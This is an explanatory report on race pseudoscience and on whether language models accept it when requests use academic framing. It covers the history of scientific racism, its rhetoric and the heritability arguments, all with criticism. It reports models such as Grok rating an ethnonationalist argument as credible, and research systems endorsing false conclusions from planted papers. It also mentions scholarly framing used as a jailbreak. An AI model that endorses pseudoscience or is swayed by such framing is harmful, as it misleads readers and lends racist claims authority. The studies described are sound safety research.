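# Race Pseudoscience from Language Models When Requests Use Academic Language

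## What counts as race pseudoscience, and what is scholarly framing?

Race pseudoscience consists of claims that human races differ innately in mind or behaviour, presented as science despite failing scientific standards. The best-known example is the claim that genes explain much of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and White Americans. The studies used to support it cannot separate the effects of genes from those of the unequal conditions in which the two groups live.

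Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, can write fluently in the style of a journal article, and their developers train them to refuse some racist requests. AI safety researchers want to know whether models respond differently when the same request is phrased in scholarly language instead of everyday words. Few experiments have tested exactly that. Most have measured something similar, so it matters how the terms are defined and what kind of test could answer the question.

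### Scientific racism, race pseudoscience and the hereditarian claim

Scientific racism is the use of science's authority to justify racial inequality. Hicks (2024), in *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science*, defines it similarly but includes justifying colonialism. Bird, Jackson and Winston (2024), in *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology*, define it as the use of scientific concepts and data to build "an enduring, biologically-based racial hierarchy". Scientific racism flourished in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and NHGRI, the US government's genome institute, notes in its explainer *Scientific Racism* that it persists in research today.

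Neither definition depends on anyone's motives. Bird and colleagues do not assume that the researchers they criticise are racists, and Hicks explains how research can serve scientific racism without containing a racist sentence. It does so through implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what language communicates beyond its literal content. A paper may only report a group difference, but readers in an unequal society may still take it as a defence of the inequality. Both definitions are convenient for judging a language model's text, because nobody has to settle what the model intended.

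The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025) defines a claim as pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to make it seem scientific. A biochemist who misreads one experiment has only done bad science, but it becomes pseudoscience if they run one sloppy experiment after another, always in support of the same rejected theory about a protein. Proponents often copy the outward signs of science, with their own conferences, associations and journals, which the historian Naomi Oreskes called "facsimile science". By the same reasoning, a model produces race pseudoscience when it repeats a claim from such a doctrine about race, but not when it simply gets a statistic about race wrong.

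The central claim of that doctrine is the hereditarian one, that genes explain much of an average difference between racial groups in test scores or behaviour. The science magazine Undark (2025) describes a version limited to intelligence. Bird and colleagues count more than 350 articles and books in this line of work since 2012, and find the claim extended to education, income and crime, with genes as a partial or even the primary cause. The evidence for it is correlational. In the United States, ancestry also correlates with family wealth, school quality, segregation and exposure to toxins, so a correlation between ancestry and test scores does not show that genes produce the gap. The hereditarian claim is also distinct from the ordinary finding that genes contribute to differences between individuals within one population, which does not show what causes a difference between groups.

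### The boundary with legitimate research

A study's topic and data do not determine whether it is race pseudoscience. McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, reported for the New York Times that fringe researchers had used data from a federally funded project on child brain development to argue that white people are intellectually superior. The project was sound, but the argument fails because such data cannot rule out environmental causes. Published papers have been misused in a similar way. The man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022 cited mainstream genetics alongside discredited race studies in his manifesto, and Scientific American's *A Field at a Crossroads* describes how he distorted the mainstream findings.

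Scholarly work differs from race pseudoscience in its standard of evidence and its handling of racial categories. Geneticists who study human variation do not treat self-identified race as interchangeable with genetic ancestry, and they have to rule out random genetic drift before attributing a difference to natural selection. In the 1970s, researchers developed models of how genes and culture evolve together, partly in response to the hereditarian claim. Lala and Feldman report in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* that the results do not fit the idea of widespread genetic differences between socially defined races.

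Research on health disparities has to use racial categories because discrimination and poverty affect racial groups unequally. More than 500 medical journals follow guidelines that require authors to say how they determined race, justify its relevance, and interpret it as a social category. But medicine also has its own debunked racial claims. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites earlier work in which four major commercial models repeated some of them. Historians of science must quote false racial theories to explain them, and a student can legitimately ask a model to summarise a 1920s eugenics tract.

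The distinction is not always clear. Bird and colleagues concede that geneticists and evolutionary biologists also use "race" in confusing and inconsistent ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people agree much more about particular cases of pseudoscience than about general criteria for it. Defenders of hereditarian research object that its critics are the ones being political, and that researchers are not responsible for what extremists do with their papers. Hicks replies that even if the critics did bring in their values, that would give no reason to think the hereditarian researchers had kept theirs out. Political bias among the critics also would not remove the confounding from a correlation.

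### How a language model learns to write and to refuse

A language model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more likely. The model learns both facts and styles this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a model that can write new Romantic poems after seeing enough Romantic poetry. A model can learn the style of a journal article in the same way, but next-word prediction does not check whether an article in that style is true.

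In later stages of training, developers train the model on examples of good answers, including some refusals, and reward the answers that human or automated graders prefer. Many companies then add filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. Because the model learns to refuse from training, it can fail to refuse when a request looks unlike those it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that getting around these safeguards has become harder, though users still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

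A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are one tool of red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Scholarly framing can serve as a jailbreak, but a student who pastes in a paragraph from a hereditarian article and asks for a summary is not trying to get around a refusal. The model may not come close to refusing, and if something goes wrong, it is that the model fails to detect a false claim.

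### The four parts of scholarly framing

Scholarly framing means presenting a request as academic. It has four parts, and a request can contain any of them without the others. A harmless example is the astrological claim that people born under Leo are bossier than other people, which is false however anyone phrases it. The professor and the survey in the table are invented.

| Part | What it adds to the request | The Leo claim with this part |
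| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic register | The vocabulary, tone and layout of scholarly writing | "Is natal solar placement in Leo predictive of elevated interpersonal dominance?" |
| Authority cue | A detail that signals expertise, such as a name, a journal or a citation | "Professor Lindqvist of the Institute for Astral Psychology thinks Leos are bossy. Are they?" |
| Stated research purpose | A scholarly reason for asking | "I'm writing a dissertation on star signs. Are Leos bossy?" |
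| Supposed evidence | Data or findings offered in support | "In a survey of 400 people, Leos came out bossier. Are they?" |

*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes something close to this full combination in health misinformation. It uses the term "clinical language shielding" for false health claims presented with medical terms, plausible reasoning and fabricated references. The parts of scholarly framing deserve different treatment. Good evidence should change an answer. A research purpose may reasonably change what kind of help is useful, since a historian wants quotations and a schoolchild may not. An expert's name deserves a little weight if the expert exists and works in the field. Academic wording deserves none, because long Latinate words and abstract nouns don't affect whether a claim is true. A model that changes its answer under scholarly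 framing has therefore not necessarily made a mistake, and finding out requires examining each part separately.

### Five things a model may do with a false claim

A model can invent support for the claim. If asked about Leos, it might cite a study that nobody ran. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* warns that models are known to make up plausible-sounding medical facts, studies and treatments.

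It can endorse the claim, which means stating it as its own conclusion, with or without references.

A model can rate a pseudoscientific claim as credible. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to score an ethnonationalist argument from 0 to 100 for scientific reliability. The argument treats ethnic groups as extended families with an evolved interest in staying genetically distinct. This argument fails because people vary genetically within such groups at least as much as between them, so the groups are not kin in any useful biological sense. In November 2025, two fast versions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, scored it 70 to 75, while models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored it between 15 and 45. Claude Opus 4.1, used through its web interface, declined to give a score in all 15 runs, saying that any number would lend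 the argument scientific standing.

A model can repeat a claim from a source without criticism. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes one of the researchers, Eyal Klang, as saying that models can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a hospital discharge note "as if it were standard care".

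Or it can describe the claim with criticism, saying who holds it, what they offer for it and why it fails.

Describing a pseudoscientific claim about race is acceptable scholarship only if the description includes criticism. Inventing support for the claim is fabrication, and endorsing it means asserting something false. Scarso and colleagues argue that leaving a claim uncensored is a defensible editorial position, but that scoring it 70 out of 100 puts it on the same scale as established science. Repeating a claim without comment also misleads, though less obviously, because readers tend to assume it is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much public confusion about climate change and vaccines to this kind of coverage.

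The criticism also has to identify what is wrong, so "This view is controversial" is not enough. Hicks points out that even well-meant research carries an unwelcome implicature when it treats a natural racial hierarchy as an open question, and a model's "some researchers argue, others disagree" does the same. One answer can mix several of the five. For example, a paragraph may contain a fabricated citation but end with a sound objection, and a grader who records only the overall tone will miss the fabrication. A refusal does none of the five, so it needs its own column in the results.

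### What a clean test would need

In the basic design, an experimenter puts the same claim to the same model in plain wording and in academic wording, then compares the answers. The main difficulty is holding everything else fixed.

A comparison between academic and plain wording must keep the claim constant. Academic prose hedges, so "Leos are bossy" easily becomes "Leo placement is associated with modestly higher dominance", and a model that accepts the second version more readily may be responding to the weaker claim. The task must stay constant too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The task changed the answers far more than paraphrase did. But as the paper notes, naming a task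 sets the register, audience and point of view together, so comparing "write a journal article" with "write a post" cannot show which of the three caused a difference.

Models also answer differently from one run to the next, and any rewording may change an answer slightly. A clean test needs repeated runs and at least two plain versions of each claim, to show how much change to expect from rewording alone. It should also compare answers claim by claim, because an unchanged error rate can hide changes in individual answers. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested whether models called genuine entertainment news fake before and after it was rewritten in another style. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 10% of the articles fake both times, but the rewriting had corrected three of its errors and caused three new ones. GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 22% to 32%, so style alone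 does not always shift answers in the direction one would expect.

Comparisons between results also have to use the same model version, date and point of access. In February 2026, Scarso and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast their ethnonationalist test argument through both the developer programming interface and the public website. It scored the argument at 75 on average through the programming interface, but at zero in 13 of 15 runs on the website. The study also included two controls, a true statement about natural selection and a long-refuted one about inheritance, and every model scored both correctly. Controls like these can show whether academic wording makes a model accept false claims in particular or simply everything. But the study had no plain-language version of its main argument, so it cannot show what effect the scientific wording had. Its average for one OpenAI model also left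 out the runs in which that model refused, 6 of 20 in November 2025, which makes the model look more compliant than it was.

To separate the effects of the four parts of scholarly framing, an experimenter would include or omit each part independently. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of every claim.

The closest study so far is not about race. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search for sources, read them and write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose one false conclusion and generated documents arguing for it, separately varying the documents' style and the prestige of the institution behind them. They counted a failure only when the final report endorsed the conclusion, not when it merely quoted or refuted it. No system reached the false conclusion without a planted document. When the documents looked like papers from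 prestigious institutions, an average of 61.0% of reports endorsed it across six open-source set-ups. Lowering the prestige but keeping the paper style reduced this to 46.2%. Keeping the prestige but changing the style to a social-media post reduced it to 37.5%, so style mattered more in these set-ups. Prestige mattered more in Google's Gemini Deep Research, where lowering it reduced endorsement from 54% to 8%, while the post style reduced it only to 28%.

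When asked to check these documents directly, all three models running the open-source systems had classed every one as misleading, so the systems failed even though their models could recognize the falsehood. It is less clear how much of the style effect comes from academic register. A document written as a paper probably contains methods and figures that a post leaves out, so the supposed evidence could explain part of the effect. The planted text was also among the sources the system read, whereas the scholarly framing of a request comes from the user.

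## How does scientific racism present itself as scholarship?

Proponents of race pseudoscience have published their own papers for decades, with abstracts, regression tables and long reference lists. Some appear in journals that exist to publish such work, and others in ordinary psychology journals. Fake papers misled the research systems in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has to fake papers for race pseudoscience because these already exist.

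### The money and the journal

Until the 1930s, proponents of scientific racism hardly needed their own institutions. Several of the best-known American psychologists belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and mainstream journals published racial comparisons. *Scientific Racism and North American Psychology* (Winston, 2020) attributes the later decline of scientific racism partly to its association with Nazi ideology and partly to effective criticism from anthropologists and psychologists. Those who still believed in a racial hierarchy then had to find support elsewhere.

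Much of that support came from Wickliffe Draper, a committed segregationist and heir to a textile-machinery fortune. The Pioneer Fund, founded in 1937, passed his money to researchers. Undark's *Draper's Millions* reports that he spent more on scientists after the Second World War, as the civil rights movement grew. One of the main recipients was Henry Garrett, a former president of the American Psychological Association who had run Columbia University's psychology department. In 1959 Garrett formed an international association to oppose racial integration on scientific grounds, and its journal, *Mankind Quarterly*, first appeared in 1961. From 1966 the journal's list of advisers included Otmar von Verschuer, the Nazi geneticist who had supervised Josef Mengele, and his name stayed on the list long after he died.

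*Mankind Quarterly* looked like a respectable journal, and one of its first issues carried a full-page appeal for donations to the University of Edinburgh on the back cover. But the English anthropologist G. Ainsworth Harrison reviewed it and found many errors, including Garrett's claim, made without evidence, that racial mixture was to blame for disease in Egypt. Such a review would hurt a new journal in most fields, but *Mankind Quarterly* had a private benefactor and its own distribution, so its editors could ignore it. In 2017 the editor at the time, Gerhard Meisenberg, said that some of his predecessors "were nutcases". He had kept the title anyway because he thought "improving an existing shoddy brand" might work better than starting with an unknown name.

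The Pioneer Fund continued after Draper died in 1972, but its assets fell from more than $3 million in 2001 to almost $300,000 in 2020. In 2019 it gave $15,000 to the Human Phenome Diversity Foundation in Ohio, whose president was Bryan Pesta, then a business professor at Cleveland State University. The university dismissed him in 2022, after the National Institutes of Health reported that he had misused its data on American children. Pesta denies misusing the data and called the investigation a "kangaroo court". These are small sums for research funding, but this kind of work costs little because an author can download data that someone else collected and post the results in an online journal that a few friends run.

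Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist who accepted a $174,000 grant from the fund in 1989, defended it to Undark, saying it supported "world-class scientists committed to answering critical questions that others feared asking". The fund also kept Thomas Bouchard's twin study going, and intelligence researchers still use that work. A grant from a segregationist's fund is a reason to check a result carefully, but it does not prove the result wrong.

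The journal is not a reliable guide to a paper's quality either. Bird and colleagues found hereditarian articles most often in *Intelligence*, *Personality and Individual Differences* and *Evolutionary Psychological Science*, none of which is a fringe title. Until 2018, Meisenberg and Richard Lynn, a psychologist who became president of the Pioneer Fund, sat on the editorial board of *Intelligence*. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded the website Retraction Watch, told Undark that outsiders cannot tell the good papers from the bad. As an author accumulates publications and citations in both fringe and mainstream journals, their record starts to look like an ordinary academic career.

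### The rhetorical moves

Euphemism is the easiest of the moves to spot. Gottfredson has described hereditary racial differences as a "socially sensitive" topic, which implies that the problem is other people's feelings. Others call themselves "race realists" or say that they study "human biodiversity", a phrase that sounds like ecology. Both terms imply that the familiar races are natural divisions with different innate minds, but human genetic variation does not fit such divisions. Meisenberg wrote in 2019 that intelligence research helps people accept "the limitations of those less well endowed by nature". The words "by nature" imply a cause that test scores cannot establish. Proponents can also redefine racism. In 1979 the psychologist Philip Vernon held that the word applied only to claims that every member of one race was inferior to another, which exempts any claim about averages.

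Dense statistics are hard for outsiders to judge. Bird and colleagues use the term "pseudo-quantitative" for work that looks like advanced genetics but omits the tests geneticists would require. Their examples include two papers by Davide Piffer, from 2015 and 2019, that use polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Piffer correlated the average scores of different populations with Lynn's estimates of national IQ and treated the correlation as a sign of natural selection, without running a test to rule out random genetic drift. Bird ran such a test in 2021, comparing African and European populations, and found no evidence of selection on cognitive traits. Such papers can mislead even when their arithmetic is correct. Lynn's work, for example, reports a correlation between skin colour and IQ as high as .92, which sounds decisive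 but does not account for poverty and discrimination.

Scientific racism also presents itself as scholarship through citation within a closed circle. In the 1950s Garrett passed some of Draper's money to a former student, Audrey Shuey, to review studies that compared the test scores of Black and White Americans. Winston notes that her book, published in 1958, obviously left out results that did not support a hereditary explanation. Segregationists adopted it as a standard text, and Shuey later joined the board of *Mankind Quarterly*. In 1969 the Berkeley psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom the Pioneer Fund also supported, cited the book in a famous article on race and IQ. To a reader who followed that citation, Shuey's book would look like an independent second opinion.

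In a more recent case, more than 140 population geneticists publicly condemned Nicholas Wade's popular book on race, *A Troublesome Inheritance*, in 2014 for misrepresenting their field. Three years later, Winegard and colleagues cited it as a scholarly source in *Evolutionary Psychological Science*. Missing refutations are a stronger warning sign than a cluster of familiar names, since people in any small specialty cite their friends.

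Scientific racism has long claimed to be free of values. In 1913 the psychologist Strong compared Black and White schoolchildren in South Carolina and treated their schools as equally good, although the state spent $14.79 on each White pupil that year and $1.68 on each Black one. The prose was calm and carefully reasoned, and Winston argues that this detachment made such work more effective than open hostility would have been, because readers give more authority to a scientist who seems impartial. Jensen and his ally Hans Eysenck later said that they were only presenting facts and that their critics had political motives. Yet Jensen asked in his 1969 article whether welfare policies "unaided by eugenic foresight" could genetically enslave part of the population. The question presupposes that genes cause poverty, which he had not shown. He also told Congress to reject affirmative action. The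 philosopher Neven Sesardic, who defends hereditarian research, was more candid. He wrote in 2005 that hereditarianism plainly does bear on politics, because the best reason for fighting racial inequality would disappear if biology explained it, though no one has proven that it does.

People who claim to be neutral often also claim that the truth is being suppressed. In the 1960s Garrett wrote of an "equalitarian hoax" that the anthropologist Franz Boas and his Jewish students had supposedly invented to bring about race mixing. This was an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and the scientific case for equality rested on evidence. The psychologist Otto Klineberg had shown in 1935 that Black army recruits from four northern states scored slightly higher on intelligence tests than White recruits from four southern ones. In 2026 the writer Richard Hanania claimed that most serious scientists privately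 know race science to be true. Turkheimer (2026), in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, replied that Hanania offered no evidence for this and was arguing from a general impression.

The complaint about suppression has some basis. Students threatened Jensen, Ulster University withdrew Lynn's emeritus title, and a Brussels university suspended the researcher Michael Woodley after the Buffalo murderer cited his work. But being punished for a view is not evidence that the view is true, and the hundreds of hereditarian publications since 2012 are hard to reconcile with a ban. Sometimes the supposed censorship is just criticism. In 2025, Pesta and two other hereditarian authors gave a dispute with Turkheimer as an example of the censorship they face, quoting a passage in which he seemed to recommend comparing heritability by race. Turkheimer replied in *Scarr-Rowe is Not About Race* (2026)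 that they had cut the phrase out of a discussion of his reservations about where such research might lead.

Finally, scientific racism draws conclusions from accepted science that the science does not support. Jensen started from the finding that IQ scores are heritable, which means that some of the variation within a population is associated with genetic variation. He then argued that the gap between Black and White Americans was partly genetic and that education programmes could do little about it. Neither conclusion follows from heritability within a population. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1970, and the University of Colorado's Institute for Behavioral Genetics (2023) has had to repeat the point.

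Hanania makes a similar inference with even fewer intermediate steps. He reasons that because human groups differ in appearance and somewhat in their genes, they must also differ in important mental traits. Turkheimer compares this to arguing that aliens must exist because the universe is so large. The argument appeals to people because they tend to supply the missing step themselves. *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* (Lala, Brown and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who see a persistent difference between racial groups often jump to a genetic explanation without any prompting. The error is also hard to catch by checking facts one at a time, because nearly every sentence in such a passage may be true except for a single faulty inference.

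### Giangrande's study of preprints

A preprint is a manuscript that researchers post online without waiting for peer review, in which independent experts check a paper for errors. Public preprint archives have sped up science, but they also let fringe authors post beside legitimate work. Evan Giangrande, a researcher at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, measured how much these authors use the archives and published the results in *Behavior Genetics* in 2026 as *The Preprint Problem*. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Are preprint servers inadvertently legitimizing scientific racism?*

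Giangrande listed everyone who published an article in *Mankind Quarterly* between 2014 and spring 2024. He searched four archives (PsyArXiv, bioRxiv, SocArXiv and OSF Preprints) for their work and found 79 preprints. He kept the 42 that dealt with differences in behaviour between human groups and recorded which traits each one examined, which groups it compared and what methods it used.

Most of the 42 preprints sorted people into racial, ethnic or national groups, and most of the comparisons concerned intelligence, cognitive ability or education. Thirty-one discussed genetics, but only 13 included a new genetic analysis. Together, the preprints had thousands of views and downloads.

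The papers presented their results as definitive despite recurring elementary errors. Many made Jensen's mistake of using heritability within one population to explain a gap between two. Others compared polygenic scores across groups of different ancestry, though the scores do not carry over reliably between groups. A few used admixture regression, which relates a trait to the proportions of a person's ancestry, without properly accounting for the social conditions associated with ancestry.

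The authors then interpreted the numbers through theories that biologists have rejected:

- According to the "cold winters" theory, people who migrated to colder climates evolved higher intelligence in order to survive. Madison Grant, an American lawyer and eugenicist, was already using a version of it in 1916 to explain the supposed superiority of northern Europeans, and its modern proponents have still not shown that such selection took place.
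- Differential-K theory holds that some minority populations evolved to have many children and invest little in them. Bird and colleagues cite demographic models in which selection acts on reproduction and lifespan in much the same way across human populations.
- "Dysgenics" is the idea that a population's genes deteriorate when marginalised groups have more children. It presupposes the genetic ranking that the other arguments fail to establish.

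Much of the data came from public or federally funded databases. Geneticists share such data so others can check and extend their work, and Undark reports that hereditarian researchers frequently reuse it to test their own hypothesis. *Typological thinking in human genomics research* notes that scientific racism has grown in volume and prominence over the same period as public genomic datasets. The shared timing does not show that one caused the other, but it is consistent with Giangrande's findings.

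Giangrande's count is probably too low, because he searched only four archives and could find only authors who had written for *Mankind Quarterly*. The count could also wrongly include critics who once wrote for the journal. The Scottish psychiatrist Ian Deary published an article there in 1991 that, by his account, attacked another paper's evidence for racial differences in intelligence. Giangrande also classified the preprints by content, which should limit such mistakes. He had co-written a critique of one of Pesta's papers with Turkheimer, so he was not a neutral observer, but anyone can repeat the search. A bigger limitation is that views and downloads do not show who read the preprints or whether those readers believed them. The study also did not examine whether chatbots and AI search tools repeat this material.

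He proposes that scientists write more precisely about race and genetics, that schools teach human genetics better, and that academics publish rebuttals and label flawed work. He also suggests that the archives warn readers that unreviewed papers may not meet basic standards. This warning would help people who visit the page, but it may be lost when someone copies the text elsewhere.

### The dispute over the label

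Critics and defenders of hereditarian research disagree about whether it is science and what journals and professional bodies should do about it. Bird and colleagues argue that it fails the standards of evidence in genetics and evolutionary biology, and that reputable psychology journals could not publish it if they adopted those standards. They want the American Psychological Association to make its guidelines on race binding for journal editors, to have editors tell reviewers about outlets such as *Mankind Quarterly*, and to make it an ethical violation for psychologists to lend professional support to racial extremists.

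Michael Woodley of Menie, the researcher whom the Brussels university had suspended, replied with colleagues in *Intelligence* in 2025. They appeal to the norms that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1942, under which scientists should share their findings, judge a claim without regard to who makes it, put the search for truth above their own interests, and keep every belief open to doubt. Woodley and colleagues hold that these norms embody centuries of experience and produce the fastest progress. They argue that Bird and colleagues would replace the norms with their opposites and open the way to broad censorship. They compare the critics' position to outlawing chemistry because terrorists make explosives. They concede that researchers should do more to prevent political misuse of their work, but say researchers are not to blame when a disturbed person misappropriates it. They also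 predict that the proposed rules would backfire by blocking much of mainstream human genetics, as well as studies that could support environmental explanations or challenge white nationalists.

Other defenders make a moral argument. Bo Winegard and colleagues wrote in 2017 that denying biological differences between populations because they make some people uncomfortable serves neither science nor society. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas argued in 2020 that if groups differ in their potential, it is unjust to assume that someone must be to blame for unequal results. Someone could accept both principles and still ask for evidence that groups differ innately in ability, which hereditarian studies have not provided.

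Hicks finds the appeal to Merton ironic because Merton wrote about the norms to defend liberal democracy against fascism, including Nazi race science. Merton also came to think that no profession could run on a single set of norms. Scientists already make exceptions that most people would accept. Ecologists keep the locations of endangered species from poachers, reviewers check work more closely when its author has a record of fraud, and climate scientists no longer treat human-caused warming as an open question.

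Hicks applies a test from negligence law to misuse, asking whether a reasonable scientist could have foreseen how others would use the work. The test suits the chemistry comparison, since chemists do support controls on weapons research. It also counts against some hereditarian researchers. Lynn and the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton were featured speakers at meetings of American Renaissance, a white nationalist organisation, and could easily have foreseen that white nationalists would cite them.

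Hicks is less convincing on the risk that the rules would also block research that challenges racial inequality. Hicks argues that little would be lost, because, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher observed, society plays down such research and exaggerates research that supports racial inequality. But Winston counts Klineberg's reanalysis of the army tests among the particularly effective critiques of the 1930s, and Bird's test for natural selection is the same kind of research. Woodley and colleagues reasonably warn that badly drafted rules could block such studies. A ban on the topic would do so, but rules about the quality of evidence should let them through.

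Most of this exchange concerns values and publishing rules, and even if Woodley and colleagues won it, Piffer's papers would still lack a test for natural selection. Even Hicks applies the term "race science" to any research, sound or unsound, that people can use to justify racial inequality, so the term is not a synonym for pseudoscience. Critics who use the label "pseudoscience" therefore have to justify it by the methods and by how proponents respond when someone shows them an error. The record here is poor, since Giangrande was still finding Jensen's mistake about heritability more than fifty years after Lewontin explained it.

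### The argument over Nathan Cofnas

The dispute reached the general press in August 2026. Cofnas, who had joined Ghent University as a postdoctoral researcher in March, publicly accused Jason Arday, a Black professor of sociology at Cambridge, of plagiarism. Aigner (2026) writes in *The Return of Race Science* that he also accused Arday of lying about his biography and claimed that Arday owed his chair to the colour of his skin. Arday resigned on 5 August and died nine days later. Ghent suspended Cofnas and opened an investigation. Joseph (2026) writes in *Nathan Cofnas’s “Hereditarian Revolution” Is a Dud* that the university later reinstated him under pressure from the Trump administration.

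Cofnas maintains that hereditarianism is a scientific position, and his academic papers argue that scientists should be free to investigate whether race and IQ are genetically connected. Some of his defenders said he was suspended for whistleblowing. Colleagues at Ghent rejected this in their *Open letter on the suspension of Nathan Cofnas at Ghent University*, writing that his department had raised concerns about his views well before Arday's death. They cited blog posts in which he called for barriers between races. In their opinion, the posts violated the university's code of conduct, so an investigation did not infringe his academic freedom.

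Pieter Beck, a philosopher of science at Ghent, points out in The Skeptic's *Why it is reasonable to label Nathan Cofnas’ race realism as pseudoscientific* that Cofnas does not analyse IQ data or carry out genetic studies. His two journal articles are philosophical defences of the freedom to do such research. But on his blog he claims that in a meritocracy Black people would disappear from almost all prominent positions outside sport and entertainment. That would happen only if the racial gap in test scores were genetic, permanent and decisive for people's careers, and he has no study that shows any of this. Beck calls the contrast between the cautious articles and the blog "strategic ambiguity".

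The weaker part of the case is that Cofnas does no empirical research, since philosophers of science often use data that other people collected. It matters more that he defends the right to ask a question in journals but announces the answer on his blog. A reader who knows that he has published in peer-reviewed journals may assume that reviewers approved the answer too. Ghent University could still have been wrong to suspend him, even if Beck is right about the science.

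## Where do its main arguments go wrong?

Cofnas's prediction about a meritocracy depends on the gap in test scores being genetic, but he leaves it to others to show that it is. Hereditarian researchers have cited the heritability of IQ, genetic differences between populations, polygenic scores, the ancestry of people with mixed backgrounds and tables of national IQ as evidence. Most of these arguments start from a true premise but draw a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

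### Heritability within and between groups

Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80%. In *Echoes of the Past*, the Stanford geneticist Marcus Feldman (2014) recounts that geneticists and statisticians found errors in Jensen's data and methods. But Jensen's argument about the racial gap would fail even with a perfect estimate, because heritability describes differences within a population, not between two populations.

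Heritability began in the 1930s as a way for breeders to predict how strongly a trait such as milk yield would respond to selective breeding. Lala and Feldman describe the common error of treating it as a fixed property of a trait, when it also depends on people's circumstances. If a country gave every child equally good schooling, one source of differences in test scores would disappear and the heritability of those scores would rise, although nobody's genes had changed. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, counts this among the facts about heritability that people repeat most often and forget most quickly.

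Lewontin answered Jensen with a thought experiment about corn. Two plots are sown with genetically varied seed that is on average the same in both. Every plant within a plot gets the same soil, water and light, so the differences in height within each plot come entirely from genes, and heritability there is 100%. But one plot has better soil, so the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

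According to *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups* (Schraiber and Edge, 2024), the behavioural geneticist John DeFries objected that Lewontin had picked an extreme case. DeFries offered an equation that connects heritability within groups to heritability between them. He built on a measure that Jay Lush had devised for breeding, where people can control much of the environment.

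The equation takes only a little algebra. Variance is a measure of how widely a set of values spreads. Call the total genetic variance of a trait G and its total observed variance P. Each has a part between groups, which reflects the differences in group averages, and a part within groups. Let r be the share of the genetic variance that lies between groups, and t the share of the observed variance that does. The parts between groups are then rG and tP, and the parts within groups are (1 − r)G and (1 − t)P. Heritability is genetic variance divided by observed variance, so the heritability between groups, B, and the heritability within groups, W, are:

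B = rG / (tP)

W = (1 − r)G / ((1 − t)P)

Rearranging the formula for W gives G/P = W(1 − t) / (1 − r). Substituting this into the formula for B gives DeFries's equation:

B = W × r(1 − t) / (t(1 − r))

Jensen repeatedly cited the apparent link between a higher W and a higher B as a reason to think heritability estimates could help explain group differences. The psychologist Russell Warne wrote that the equation's existence was enough to prove Lewontin wrong. But B also depends on r, which measures how far the groups differ genetically, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Although researchers can calculate t from test scores and estimate W from studies of relatives, they cannot estimate r without controlling the environment, as DeFries acknowledged.

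Suppose W is 0.6 and t is 0.15. The table shows the results for four possible values of r. Its last column applies to a comparison of two groups.

| r | B | Genetic difference as a share of the observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.05 | About 0.18 | About 42%, in either direction |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | About 77%, in either direction |
| 0.30 | About 1.46 | About 121%, in either direction |

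The same W is therefore compatible with a genetic contribution of zero and with a contribution larger than the gap itself. B can exceed 1 because the environment may offset part of a genetic difference.

B also does not show which group the genes favour. For two groups, it is the squared genetic difference divided by the squared observed gap, and squaring removes the sign. Suppose plants in a north plot average 10 cm taller than those in a south plot, and B is 0.36. The genetic difference must be 6 cm, because 36/100 is 0.36. Genes might make the north plants 6 cm taller, with better soil adding another 4 cm. But B would also be 0.36 if genes made the north plants 6 cm shorter and better soil made them 16 cm taller.

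Lewontin and Feldman called the equation tautological in the 1970s. Schraiber and Edge agree, and compare it to the formula that expresses a variable's variance in terms of its average. That formula is correct, but someone who knows only the average knows nothing about the variance.

Fuerst and Warne argue in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, a comment the journal declined to publish, that the title of Schraiber and Edge's paper is misleading. Assumptions that restrict r could make heritability within groups informative, and Schraiber and Edge accept that evolutionary models may narrow r's range. But Roseman and Bird, in *Between-group heritability and the status of hereditarianism as an evolutionary science*, find that hereditarian work lacks the necessary theory. Their model of traits that evolve by chance instead of selection predicts a much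 smaller difference between groups than hereditarians claim.

Geneticists still disagree about the size of W for many traits. *Missing Heritability*, a survey of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an example from the Harvard geneticist Alexander Gusev. Twin studies put the heritability of teacher-reported ADHD at 69%, but studies that search for the responsible variants put it at 5%. Twin studies may count some effects of upbringing as genetic, and the DNA studies may miss rare variants. Resolving this disagreement would give a better estimate of W but not a value for r.

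### From different genes to different averages

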